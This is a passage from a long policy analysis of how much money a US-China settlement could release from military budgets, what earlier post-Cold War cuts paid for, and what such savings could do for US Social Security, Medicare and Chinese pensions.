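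Adjusting for prices gives much higher figures. If a Chinese recruit costs a third as much as an American one, converting the Chinese army's wage bill at the market exchange rate makes three Chinese recruits look like one American. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by comparing what money buys at local prices. Across the whole economy, a yuan buys about twice as much in China as the exchange rate implies, so applying that ratio to SIPRI's figure would bring it to nearly $700 billion. But the ratio is based on a basket of goods and services that includes haircuts and rents, so it suits soldiers' pay fairly well but is a poor guide to the price of jet engines or advanced chips.

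Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated China's military spending in 2022 at $711 billion by adding missing items and adjusting for prices. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham criticised such estimates in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2024, arguing that anyone who adds items to the Chinese total should add the matching American ones, such as nuclear warheads, which the Department of Energy pays for. They estimated China's 2024 spending at about $470 billion, or 36 per cent of a comparable American total of $1.3 trillion.

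| Estimate of China's military spending | Year | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2026 | 277 |
| SIPRI | 2025 | 336 |
| Pentagon | 2024 | 330–450 |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham | 2024 | about 470 |
| Eaglen | 2022 | 711 |

The dispute matters a great deal for judging the military balance but less for estimating a peace dividend. Adjusting for China's lower prices raises an estimate because China gets more force for its money, but it doesn't give the finance ministry more yuan to save. Missing items do count toward the dividend, because the government pays for them. SIPRI's figure includes many of these items and converts them at the market exchange rate, so it is the best of the five for calculating what China could release. Any savings would also buy more in Chinese hospitals than the dollar figure suggests.

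### How much is due to the other country

People with opposite aims have reasons to make the share of military spending that goes to the rivalry sound large. The Heritage Foundation, which supports the 2027 request, writes in *President Trump’s FY 2027 Defense Budget Request* (2026) that the national strategy is to defend the homeland and deter China. China Daily says that much of the 2026 US military budget would be used against China. Neither gives a figure for the share, and neither country's budget lists one.

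The Pacific Deterrence Initiative, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal 2021, is the closest thing the US defence budget has to a label for spending aimed at China. It has no separate funding, and only lists items from elsewhere in the budget, such as bases, missile defences and exercises in the western Pacific. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2025 put $9.9 billion on the list, a little over 1 per cent of its budget. That is certainly too low as a measure of spending on China, because the list leaves out most of the ships and aircraft that would fight a war with it. SIPRI mentions Virginia-class submarines among the programmes that serve to deter China, and the US allocated $13.9 billion to them alone in 2025.

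Another way to estimate the savings is to price a smaller force. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses budgets for Congress, designed three forces that would each cost $1 trillion, or 14 per cent, less over ten years than the plans of the time. One shrank every part of the armed forces in proportion. The others gave up some tasks, for example by leaving more of the fighting in regional wars to allies. In 2019 the Sustainable Defense Task Force, a group advocating a more restrained foreign policy, proposed savings of $1.25 trillion over a decade. Both exercises suggest that the US could save $100 billion a year or somewhat more.

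But neither isolates the savings that depend on the rivalry with China. The CBO chose the size of the cut first and then looked for forces to fit it, while the task force also objected to wars in the Middle East and to wasteful purchasing. Some of their savings would be available without a settlement, and a settlement might allow others that they didn't consider.

For China, the best-known figure comes from internal research by Taiwan's armed forces, which Reuters obtained. The researchers multiplied the flights and days at sea they had observed in the western Pacific by the likely cost of fuel, maintenance and pay. They estimated that China spent about $15 billion on such activity in 2023, or 7 per cent of its defence budget, and about $21 billion in 2024. The estimates include exercises unrelated to Taiwan. They leave out the much larger cost of buying the missiles, landing ships and aircraft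 that an invasion or blockade would require, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say how many it would have bought anyway.

SIPRI's long-run figures suggest that military spending wouldn't automatically drop if US-China relations improved. The US named China a strategic competitor in 2017, yet the share of GDP it spends on its military fell over the decade, and China's stayed at 1.7 per cent. If the rivalry were the main influence on total spending, both shares should have risen. China's leaders seem to let the military budget grow with the economy, and the rivalry may have changed what the forces buy more than how much money they get. Both shares might have been lower in a calmer decade, so the figures don't show that the rivalry cost nothing.

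Much military spending would remain even after a settlement. The Senate committee's bill sets aside $202.9 billion, about 19 per cent of its total, for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. A smaller force would need fewer people, but friendlier relations with China wouldn't lower the cost of each one. The committee also lists Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats alongside China, and the war with Iran has used up munitions that the Pentagon wants to replace. The Pentagon has requested $71.4 billion for nuclear forces, according to *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026), and Russia's arsenal alone would justify most of that. China would still have a disputed border with India, and its army's duties would still include keeping the Communist Party in power.

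The rivalry also costs other countries money. Japan raised its military spending by 61 per cent between 2016 and 2025, partly because of China, and Taiwan's government has pledged to raise its own from 2.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 towards 5 per cent by 2030. The savings could be large relative to those economies, but they depend on how China behaves towards its neighbours as well as on a US-China agreement.

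### Three kinds of AI spending

Discussions of the AI race often combine military budgets, public research and private investment, although only the first two are public money.

The Pentagon first listed autonomous systems separately in its fiscal 2026 budget request, at $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for aircraft and only about $1.2 billion for software and making different systems work together, so a strict count of AI would be much lower. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon wants tens of billions more for drones and the industry that makes them, mostly through reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Details Massive Drone, Industrial Base Investment In FY ‘27* (2026). With reconciliation stalled, most of that increase has no funding. China publishes no figure for military AI. In 2021, Georgetown University researchers estimated from Chinese purchasing records that the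 armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and the real amount is probably much higher now.

Even the whole $13.4 billion is only 1.4 per cent of US military spending. An agreement limited to military AI would therefore release very little money, however useful it was for safety. Most of the potential savings are in ships, aircraft, missiles and the people who operate them, and governments won't cut those unless they also become less worried about a war over Taiwan.

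Public spending on AI research is smaller still. American civilian agencies spent roughly $3 billion a year on it in the mid-2020s. China publishes no comparable total, though it set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in 2025. Both governments also subsidise chip factories, a cost of the rivalry that doesn't appear in military budgets. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants, but by early 2025 the government had promised most of it to companies and couldn't easily redirect it. If relations improved, neither country would have much reason to cut public research, since joint projects would need the same laboratories and staff.

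Private investment is far larger than both. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors to expect combined capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. That is almost seven times what the US would save by cutting military spending by a tenth.

A settlement wouldn't make the money that companies are spending on AI data centres available for public use, because it belongs to shareholders and lenders. The companies are building because they expect customers to pay for AI, and because each fears losing those customers to the others. Both reasons would remain after a settlement with China. If the companies did build less, they could repay debt, buy back shares or invest in something else. A government could get the money only through taxes. Better relations might increase the investment, because Nvidia and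 other American companies would have more Chinese customers. A treaty that limited the training of the largest models could reduce it, but the savings would still go to investors.

China is a partial exception, because the state pays for more of the construction. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese investment in AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, including about 400 billion ($56 billion) from government sources. Officials could redirect some of that government money, but much of it pays for data centres that serve ordinary businesses, and the government wants those for economic growth whatever its relations with the US.

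### Three scenarios

The calculations below use SIPRI's figures for 2025 and exclude the cost of cancelling contracts and laying people off, which would offset some of the early savings. They show what each country would save if it made the change, whether or not a settlement would cause it.

**Holding spending flat in real terms.** This releases nothing from today's budget. It only saves the growth that would otherwise have happened, so the answer depends on a forecast. The simplest is to continue the trend of 2016 to 2025, which covers nine years of growth:

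- The US grew by 11 per cent in total, and 1.11^(1/9) is about 1.012, or 1.2 per cent a year.
- China grew by 62 per cent, and 1.62^(1/9) is about 1.055, or 5.5 per cent a year.
- In the first year of a freeze, the US would save $954 billion × 1.2%, or about $11 billion, and China $336 billion × 5.5%, or about $18 billion.
- By the fifth year, American spending would have grown by 6 per cent and Chinese spending by 31 per cent, so the savings would be $57 billion and $103 billion.

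The Chinese forecast is firmer than the American one. The defence publisher Janes expects Chinese spending to reach nearly $418 billion by 2030 (Nishanth P and Sankar, *China announces defence budget increase of 7%*), which would put the saving at about $82 billion if Janes counts roughly as SIPRI does. American spending is harder to forecast because the Pentagon released no five-year plan in 2026, so the Congressional Budget Office (2026) had to base its projections to 2040 on a single year's request. *Golden Dome, out-years and lots of missiles* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the White House projects a fall in defence spending after the $1.5 trillion year. A freeze would save much more than $57 billion if Congress would otherwise have granted most of Trump's request, but Congress shows no sign of doing so.

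**A 10 per cent cut** would release $95 billion a year in the US and $34 billion in China. The US figure is close to what the CBO and the task force thought a smaller force could save, which makes this the most realistic of the three as a result of accommodation. The savings would be modest relative to total spending, at about 1.4 per cent of US federal spending, which was around $7 trillion in 2025, and less than 1 per cent of China's public spending, which BOFIT's *China’s budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026) gives as 28.7 trillion yuan.

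**A fall of one percentage point in the military burden.** One per cent of GDP is spending divided by the burden:

- For the US, $954 billion ÷ 3.1 = $308 billion.
- For China, $336 billion ÷ 1.7 = $198 billion.

| Released per year | United States | China | Cut from the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, first year | $11 billion | $18 billion | none |
| Flat spending, fifth year | $57 billion | $103 billion | none |
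| 10 per cent cut | $95 billion | $34 billion | 10% each |
| One point of GDP | $308 billion | $198 billion | US 32%, China 59% |

The equal cuts in the last row would favour the US. If both countries gave up one point of GDP, the US would have $646 billion left and China $138 billion, so the US would spend 4.7 times as much as China, up from 2.8 times now. No Chinese government would accept that while it still regarded the US as a possible enemy. China could more safely reduce its burden to 0.7 per cent of GDP by holding spending flat while its economy grew, which would take about 20 years at 4.5 per cent growth a year. The US would need about as long to fall from 3.1 to 2.1 per cent the same way if its economy grew by 2 per cent a year.

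Both governments might also use what a settlement saves to borrow less rather than spend it elsewhere, since both run large deficits. The House Republicans who refused to add $350 billion to the national debt would presumably want to do so. China's budget deficit last year was 5.7 trillion yuan, according to BOFIT, and a saving of a full point of GDP would cover only about a quarter of it. How much a settlement would do for [health and pensions] depends as much on whether governments spend the saving or borrow less as on the size of the cut.

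### Trump's proposal to halve the budgets

On 13 February 2025, Trump told reporters that he wanted to meet Xi and Vladimir Putin and suggest that the US, China and Russia halve their military budgets. Based on SIPRI's figures for 2025, this would free up $477 billion a year in the US, $168 billion in China and $95 billion in Russia, a total of $740 billion.

China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the US, as the biggest spender, should set an example, and that China's spending was limited and necessary. Later that month, Putin called the idea good and suggested that the US and Russia could start and China could join later, but the ministry repeated that China's spending was necessary.

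The reply was self-serving, but it reflected a reasonable objection. Equal percentage cuts would preserve the 2.8 to 1 American lead that China has spent three decades trying to reduce. The US could object just as reasonably to going first, since it would be giving up that lead in return for only a promise. A serious negotiation would have to start from unequal cuts or limits on particular weapons, and Trump doesn't appear to have followed up his suggestion by proposing either.

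Three weeks after Trump proposed halving the US defence budget, China announced a 7.2 per cent increase in its own, and it added another 7 per cent in March 2026. Russia's defence spending rose by 5.9 per cent in 2025. Less than 14 months after his proposal, Trump asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence.

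## What earlier cuts in military spending paid for

The end of the Cold War brought the largest fall in arms spending in decades, so it offers the best evidence on where such savings go. Clements, Gupta and Schiff (1997), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated that world military spending fell by nearly 3 per cent of GDP in the decade after 1985. Had governments kept spending at the 1985 rate, they would have spent $720 billion more in 1995.

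In most countries, little of the money saved seems to have gone to new programmes. The economists studied 80 developing and formerly communist countries between 1985 and 1992. The 51 that reduced their military burden cut it by 2 per cent of GDP on average and their other spending by 1.6 per cent, mostly by investing less. They used the savings mainly to shrink their deficits and sometimes to lower taxes.

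Many of these governments were short of money, so part of the peace dividend went to avoiding deeper cuts in other spending. Clements and colleagues found signs of this in the ten developing countries with the deepest military cuts. Social spending rose by an average of 2.1 per cent of GDP in the seven with data. Avoided cuts are easy to miss because budgets don't list the clinics a government would otherwise have closed.

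### The United States, 1986 to 2000

US military spending fell by more than half as a share of GDP in 14 years. The table combines figures from the Office of Management and Budget's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2004, Historical Tables* and *Fiscal Policy and Social Security Policy During the 1990s* (Elmendorf, Liebman and Wilcox, 2001).

| Federal budget, per cent of GDP | 1986 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
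| Defence | 6.2 | 3.0 | −3.2 |
| Social Security (public pensions) | 4.5 | 4.2 | −0.3 |
| Programmes for people on low incomes | 1.5 | 2.3 | +0.8 |
| Domestic programmes with yearly budgets | 3.3 | 3.1 | −0.2 |
| Interest on the debt | 3.1 | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| Tax and other receipts | 17.5 | 20.6 | +3.1 |
| Balance | −5.0 | +2.4 | +7.4 |

The balance improved by 7.4 points, and the fall in defence spending accounts for 3.2 of them, or 43 per cent. Higher receipts contributed almost as much. Nobody can trace particular dollars from defence cuts to debt repayment, but no large civilian programme grew enough to have absorbed the savings. Programmes for people on low incomes did grow, largely because of Medicaid, which pays for their health care. But Henderson, in *US Federal Budget Restraint in the 1990s*, notes that Medicaid eligibility had been expanding through the 1980s, so much of that growth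 was already coming.

Congress had also made the savings hard to spend. Its 1990 budget deal set separate limits for defence and domestic programmes for three years, so money cut from defence could only go towards reducing the deficit. Critics objected to these "firewalls", for example in The Christian Science Monitor's *Budget ‘Firewalls’ Lock in Old Priorities*, but the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to remove them in 1992. When surpluses appeared, President Clinton wanted to save them for Social Security and in the meantime used them to pay down debt. Elmendorf and colleagues, who had all served in his administration, write that the next administration used up much of the expected surplus on a tax cut in less than six months. They call this a missed chance to pay in advance for future pensions and health care.

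Science did badly at first. Much federal research was military, and total federal spending on research and development fell from about 1.2 per cent of GDP in the mid-1980s to less than 0.7 per cent in 2000. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Medical research gained later, when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. By then the federal budget deficit had gone, and legislators no longer had to take the money from something else.

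### China after 1979

China's military spending fell from a peak of 5.43 per cent of GDP in 1979, the year of its war with Vietnam, to 1.26 per cent in 2017, according to China Services Info's *Number of noncombatants in Chinese military almost halved*, which summarises a government white paper. Most of the fall came in the 1980s, and by 1989 the official defence budget was about 1.5 per cent of GDP.

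In April 1985 the Communist Party leader, Hu Yaobang, announced that China would demobilise a million of its roughly four million soldiers. Deng Xiaoping, who held the real power, said the purpose was to save money, though some diplomats took the cut as a signal to Vietnam and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troop Cut to Save Money, Deng Says*. In his *Speech At An Enlarged Meeting of the Military Commission* (1985), Deng told his generals that a smaller army would fight better. China made the cut without a treaty and without waiting for other countries to disarm. Deng had concluded that a major war was unlikely for many years, and he put economic growth first.

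The white paper also says that defence fell from 17.37 to 5.14 per cent of government spending. Dividing defence's share of GDP by its share of the budget shows that the whole budget shrank as well, from about 31 per cent of GDP in 1979 to 25 per cent in 2017, and it was far smaller still in the mid-1990s. Much of the money stayed with farms, firms and households, which the reforms allowed to keep more of what they earned. The savings did not produce a welfare state. Public health care suffered, and patients' out-of-pocket payments rose from about 20 per cent of China's health spending in 1978 to about 60 per cent in 2001.

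China's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year in the 1980s, but the military savings can explain only a small part of that. If all 4 points of GDP had gone into investment, and every 4 yuan invested had raised yearly output by 1 yuan, annual growth would have risen by about 1 point. The rest must have come mainly from letting farmers and companies sell for profit. Still, a richer China could later afford hospitals and pensions that no reallocation of the 1979 budget would have paid for.

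### Western Europe and Russia

NATO's European members spent about 3 per cent of GDP on defence in the late 1980s and about 2 per cent in 2000. Europe's welfare states grew over the same years, but lower defence spending can't have paid for most of that growth. In Germany, public social spending rose by roughly 4 per cent of GDP in the 1990s, mainly because of reunification and unemployment, while defence spending fell by little more than 1 per cent of GDP. European governments were also trying to reduce their deficits to qualify for the euro.

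The evidence across countries is also mixed. Clements and colleagues found that of the five industrial countries that cut military spending the most between 1985 and 1992, three spent more on health, education and housing, while the other two reduced their total spending.

Russia cut its arms purchases by about two-thirds in 1992, but its economy shrank by around 40 per cent during the decade. Such a cut frees nothing for civilians when the whole economy shrinks that much. For example, an economy of 100 might spend 10 on its armed forces. If it shrinks to 60 and halves the military share to 5 per cent, military spending falls from 10 to 3, but the amount left for everything else also falls, from 90 to 57. Male life expectancy in Russia dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Russia's experience is weak evidence of what a planned reduction would do in a stable economy, but it shows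 why a peace dividend shouldn't be judged by the military share of the economy alone.

### Why so little reaches public services

A model in Davoodi, Clements and colleagues (2001), *Military Spending, the Peace Dividend, and Fiscal Adjustment*, helps to explain the pattern. A government cares about private consumption (C), military spending (M) and other public spending (O), and tries to make the following as large as possible:

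W = C^α × M^β × O^γ

The exponents show how much weight the government gives to each. When a threat recedes, β falls and the government wants less military spending (M). In the model, a share γ/(α + γ) of the money released goes to other public spending and α/(α + γ) goes back to households. If households consume 60 per cent of GDP and civilian public spending is 20 per cent, α is three times γ, so public services get 25 cents of each dollar released. The model leaves out private investment and political pressure, but its logic is sound, because a government that was content with the balance between taxes and services before the cut has no reason to spend the whole saving on services.

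Davoodi and colleagues then studied 100 countries from 1972 to 1994, excluding formerly communist ones. To estimate how much of the fall in military spending came from lower world tension, they measured tension first by the number of nuclear tests and then by the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe. Lower tension explained 66 per cent of the fall after the Cold War when measured by nuclear tests, but only 34 per cent when measured by the Clock. Lower spending by neighbours explained about another quarter.

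A US-China settlement could lead other Asian countries to spend less on their militaries as their neighbours cut back, but this effect is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The estimates imply that when neighbours reduce their military burden by 10 per cent, a country reduces its own by about 1.5 per cent. Elsewhere, the paper equates a 1.5 per cent reduction by neighbours with a fall in a country's own military spending of 0.9 per cent of GDP. That is about a hundred times too much and seems to come from misreading coefficients in logarithms.

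Civilian public spending in these countries rose by 2 per cent of GDP between 1972–85 and 1986–94, while military spending fell by 0.7 per cent of GDP. Even if all the savings had gone to civilian programmes, they would have covered only about a third of the increase.

The newest large study, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), looks at increases in military spending. The IMF used data on 164 countries since 1946 and found 215 "booms", in which military spending, averaged over two years, rose by at least 1 per cent of GDP. Governments borrowed about two-thirds of the extra money. Social spending didn't fall on average, but it fell by about 1 per cent of GDP in the quarter of booms that governments financed mainly by cutting other spending. If cuts work like booms in reverse, most of the savings will go to lower borrowing, as they did in the US. The IMF didn't test that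 assumption, and a government may find it easier to stop borrowing than to start a new health programme.

### Do military cuts help growth?

Economists disagree more about how military cuts affect growth than about how they affect the budget. Knight, Loayza and Villanueva (1996), in *The Peace Dividend*, added military spending to a standard model of economic growth and estimated its effects by comparing countries with each other and over time. They found that military spending slows growth by reducing investment and putting resources to less productive use. In their simulations, the cuts of the late 1980s produced a substantial long-run gain in output. An earlier version of the paper (Knight and colleagues, 1995) also projected gains from the further cuts that a secure global peace would allow.

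The IMF found in 2026 that GDP was more than 3 per cent higher after a peacetime boom in military spending than it would otherwise have been. Its estimates of the "multiplier", the change in GDP for each extra dollar of military spending, were close to 1, though estimates in other studies range from below 1 to about 2.

The disagreement is partly about the time span. In the short run, military spending creates demand, because soldiers and shipbuilders spend their wages. A 10 per cent cut in the US would remove $95 billion of demand and, with a multiplier of 1, lower GDP by about 0.3 per cent if nothing replaced it. Spending the money on nurses or laboratories would make up for most of the loss. In the long run, what the money builds matters more, and a factory or a school adds more to later output than a tank does. A cut can therefore lower output slightly in the first years and raise it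 over 20 years. The American economy adjusted well to earlier cuts. According to Henderson, unemployment fell from 7.8 per cent in 1992 to 4.0 per cent in 2000, and growth averaged 4.0 per cent in the second half of the 1990s.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A growing economy brings in more tax, which a government may spend on weapons, so military spending can appear to help growth. War raises military spending and destroys output, which makes the spending appear to hurt growth. The IMF tried to avoid both errors by focusing on booms in military spending caused by events abroad or alliance decisions, rather than by conditions at home. This is better than a simple comparison, but such events may also hurt trade and investment, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

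Military spending has also paid for research with civilian uses, including work that helped to create the internet and satellite navigation. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research, much of it military, led companies to increase their own by 5 or 6 per cent. That is a good reason to protect research when cutting a defence budget, but a weaker reason to avoid the cuts, because civilian laboratories might achieve as much or more with the same money, without the secrecy that slows the spread of military inventions.

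### Bases, arms workers and regions

Savings from military cuts are spread over a whole country, while the losses fall on particular towns. The US armed forces shrank by almost 800,000 people between 1987 and 2000, and the arms industry lost around 1.5 million jobs. Southern California, where much of the aerospace industry was based, stayed in recession longer than the rest of the country.

Members of Congress usually fight to keep a base in their own district, even if they favour closing bases in general. Congress therefore let an independent commission draw up lists of closures, and could only accept or reject each list as a whole. Four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases. The closures cost about $22 billion and saved nearly $7 billion a year once complete, so the early savings went largely on moving units and cleaning up polluted land.

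China closed or converted many of the arms factories it had built deep inland to survive a Soviet attack. In a study for the International Labour Office, Lin describes how large plants in the remote south-west switched to civilian production. Many of them struggled to earn a profit because they were poorly located and lacked commercial experience. The army also ran hotels, farms and trading companies to make up for its smaller budget, so some of the apparent saving was spending that had moved off the official budget. These businesses led to smuggling and corruption, and in 1998 the party leadership ordered the army to give up most of them.

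Former rivals may have to share these costs. In 1990 West Germany agreed to give the Soviet Union 12 billion marks, much of it to house the troops leaving East Germany, and to lend it another 3 billion interest-free. Officers with no homes to return to would have had good reason to resist the withdrawal.

A US-China settlement would create similar groups of losers, from submarine builders in Connecticut to missile factories in China. They would start lobbying at once, while the patients and pensioners who might gain wouldn't yet know whether they would. The American firewalls show that rules can determine who benefits before the money arrives. Legislators who wanted the savings to go to health could likewise commit a fixed share to a health fund in advance, though a later legislature could undo this, as happened to Clinton's plans for the surplus.

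### Proposals for a global dividend

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the broadest recent case for spending less on the military in a September 2025 report, *The Security We Need*. The report put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024 and warned that it could reach $6.6 trillion by 2035. It estimated that spending less than 4 per cent of the 2024 amount each year could end world hunger by 2030. The comparison shows the scale well, but it assumes that money is the main obstacle to ending hunger. Several of the worst recent famines happened in wars where armed groups blocked food deliveries.

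The physicists Carlo Rovelli and Matteo Smerlak offered a more precise plan in December 2021, with the support of more than 50 Nobel laureates. All UN member states would negotiate a cut in military spending of 2 per cent a year for five years. Half the savings would go to a UN-supervised global fund to address pandemics, climate change and extreme poverty, and governments would keep the rest.

If only the US and China took part, their spending in the fifth year would be 9.6 per cent below SIPRI's 2025 figures, close to the 10 per cent cut in the scenarios above. Compared with flat spending, they would save about $377 billion over the five years, of which $188 billion would go to the fund. The small yearly steps would give each side time to check that the other had kept its word, which fits Jervis's advice to break up large bargains. But equal percentage cuts would preserve the American lead,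 which was also China's objection to Trump's proposal to halve the budgets. Governments that used their last peace dividend to reduce their own deficits might also not want to give half of the next one to the fund.

Ten weeks after the physicists published their plan, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The cost of cutting too early

European governments have since argued that they took their peace dividend too early and for too long. Germany set up a €100 billion special fund for its armed forces in 2022, and in June 2025 the NATO countries promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related security by 2035, including 3.5 per cent on core military needs. The IMF calculates that the planned build-up in a group of EU countries will cost an extra 1.3 per cent of GDP a year by 2030, compared with spending before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

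A country that spent 1.5 per cent of GDP on defence instead of 2 per cent for 20 years saved 10 per cent of a year's GDP. If it now has to spend 3.5 per cent instead of 2, it will use up that saving in less than seven years. Rebuilding a military can also cost more than maintaining one, because the factories have closed and the skilled workers have retired.

Whether the savings were a mistake depends on whether higher spending would have prevented the invasion, and there are reasons to doubt that it would have. NATO's European members together spent several times as much as Russia in 2021, and Russia attacked a country outside the alliance. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), cited by the IMF, found that higher military spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short term but led to a small, lasting fall in conflict over the long term. But an average over many countries can hide cases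 where deterrence matters a great deal, and a shortage of ammunition did limit how much Europe could send to Ukraine.

The objection is strongest against cuts that take a long time to reverse. A navy can restore its patrols and exercises within months, but if it stops ordering submarines for ten years, it may need another ten to rebuild the shipyards and replace the welders. A cautious government would cut operations first and shipbuilding last. For China, this would mean fewer flights and voyages in the western Pacific. That would save much less than buying fewer ships and missiles, but China could resume the patrols quickly if the US broke the agreement.

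## What the money could do for health and pensions

If governments spent a future peace dividend on public services, pensions and health care would have the largest claims on it. In both the United States and China, the number of retired people is growing faster than the number of workers who support them. Their main pension systems are now about equally stretched. The American system has 2.6 workers for each person drawing benefits, according to the Social Security Administration. China's scheme for urban workers has the same ratio, with 395 million contributors and 152 million pensioners, according to the Ministry of Civil Affairs' bulletin on ageing, *2025年度国家老龄事业发展公报*.

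### The American shortfall

Americans pay for Social Security mainly through a tax on wages. A similar tax pays for hospital care under Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The money goes into trust funds, which may pay benefits only from their own income and reserves and cannot borrow. Bessent, who leads the talks with China, is also the managing trustee of these funds. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) gives these forecasts:

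| Fund | Reserves run out | Share of benefits the fund could then pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions for retirees and survivors | late 2032 | 78% |
| Medicare hospital care | spring 2033 | 89% |
| Retirement and disability funds, if Congress merged them | summer 2034 | 83% |

Unless Congress acts, retirees will lose 22 per cent of their pensions six years from now. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, estimates that a cut of about this size would take $18,400 a year from a typical couple retiring in 2033. Its *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) adds that the Congressional Budget Office expects a deeper cut, averaging 28 per cent.

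Social Security will pay out $270 billion more than it collects this year, excluding interest on its reserves, and $3.8 trillion more over ten years. The hospital fund's shortfall is much smaller. It should have a surplus of $6.2 billion this year, then a deficit of $10.5 billion in 2027 and $44 billion by 2030, according to HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers.

The outlook for pensions has worsened since last year, mostly because the trustees now expect fewer births and fewer immigrants, and so fewer future workers. Congress's 2025 tax law also made it worse by reducing the income tax that retirees pay on their benefits, because that tax goes back into the funds.

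### What each scenario would buy in the United States

The larger health insurance subsidies introduced during the pandemic expired at the end of 2025. The CBO estimated that year that extending them permanently would cost $350 billion over ten years and give 3.8 million more people insurance in 2035. In 2019, it estimated that adding dental, hearing and eye care to Medicare would cost $358 billion over ten years, though the cost would be higher today. Each estimate averages about $35 billion a year.

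| Scenario | Released per year | Part of this year's Social Security gap | A health cost it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, first year | $11 billion | 4% | The hospital fund's deficit in 2027 |
| Flat spending, fifth year | $57 billion | 21% | The hospital fund's deficit in 2030 |
| 10 per cent cut | $95 billion | 35% | Both measures priced by the CBO |
| One point of GDP | $308 billion | all of it | Both measures, four times over |

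A modest settlement could therefore do a good deal for health care but not much for pensions. A 10 per cent cut in the military budget would release 0.31 per cent of GDP a year. Kept up for decades, it would almost cover the hospital fund's deficit at its peak, which the trustees expect to be 0.32 per cent of GDP in 2042. The deficit could be larger, though. The trustees' main estimate of the fund's 75-year shortfall is 0.56 per cent of taxable wages, but the committee's *Analysis of the 2026 Medicare Trustees' Report* (2026) gives a range that reaches 1.38 per cent.

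Only the largest scenario comes close to closing Social Security's funding gap. The Social Security Administration projects that the gap will be 1.30 per cent of GDP in 2050, so 1 per cent of GDP would cover 77 per cent of it that year.

| Year | Social Security gap, per cent of GDP | Part that one point of GDP would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.84 | all, with 0.16 left over |
| 2034 | 0.94 | all, with 0.06 left over |
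| 2040 | 1.08 | 93% |
| 2050 | 1.30 | 77% |
| 2085 | 2.36 | 42% |

The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that Social Security's funding gap will average about 1.5 per cent of GDP over the next 75 years, so one percentage point of GDP would cover about two-thirds of it.

The reserves would also last much longer. The retirement and disability funds together hold $2.56 trillion, or about 8 per cent of GDP. If Congress paid in one percentage point of GDP every year from 2027, the funds would roughly break even until the late 2030s and then start to draw on their reserves. Adding up the yearly gaps in the trustees' forecast suggests that the reserves would last until about 2060 instead of 2034, provided that interest on them kept pace with economic growth.

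No plausible settlement would release a full point by 2027. A freeze on military spending would take about 20 years to release that much, and the retirement fund would have run out long before then. Congress will therefore have to raise taxes, cut benefits or borrow whatever happens with China. The committee calculates that Congress could close the whole 75-year gap now by raising the payroll tax by a third, from 12.4 to about 16.7 per cent of wages, or by cutting all benefits by a quarter. A later peace dividend could make those changes smaller or let Congress reverse some of them.

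### Why Congress would have to act twice

Congress votes on most defence spending every year, but Social Security and Medicare continue under standing laws until Congress changes them. Payroll taxes provide 91 per cent of the income of Social Security's retirement fund. If Congress cut the defence budget and did nothing else, the Treasury would borrow less, but the retirement fund would not last any longer.

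The fund's reserves are Treasury bonds. When the fund cashes them in to pay pensions, the Treasury has to find the money, usually by borrowing it, so the shortfall already adds to federal borrowing. In 2032 the fund loses its legal right to draw more of this money. To move that date, Congress would have to pass a second law crediting the fund with money from general taxes.

Congress has put general revenue into Social Security before, when it temporarily cut the payroll tax in 2011 and 2012 to help the economy and made up the fund's losses. But Senate rules bar changes to Social Security from reconciliation bills, so a permanent transfer would normally need 60 of the 100 senators. Some of the programme's strongest supporters might also object. President Franklin Roosevelt insisted on payroll contributions because he thought workers who had paid for their pensions would have a right to them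 that no later politician could take away. A pension that depended on savings from defence would be easier to cut if relations with China worsened again.

General taxes pay for about three-quarters of Medicare's cover for doctors and medicines, and the law raises that contribution automatically as costs grow. This cover therefore doesn't need a peace dividend to stay solvent, but it is one of the main reasons the government borrows so much. The federal deficit was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, and even a peace dividend of a full point of GDP would reduce it by only a sixth.

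### China's two pensions

China has a fairly generous pension for people with formal jobs in cities and a very small one for almost everyone else. The average pension for urban employees was 3,498 yuan a month in 2025. Farmers and other residents without formal jobs got an average of 287 yuan (about $40), according to *Investing in people, in Rmb20 instalments*, a commentary in the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology.

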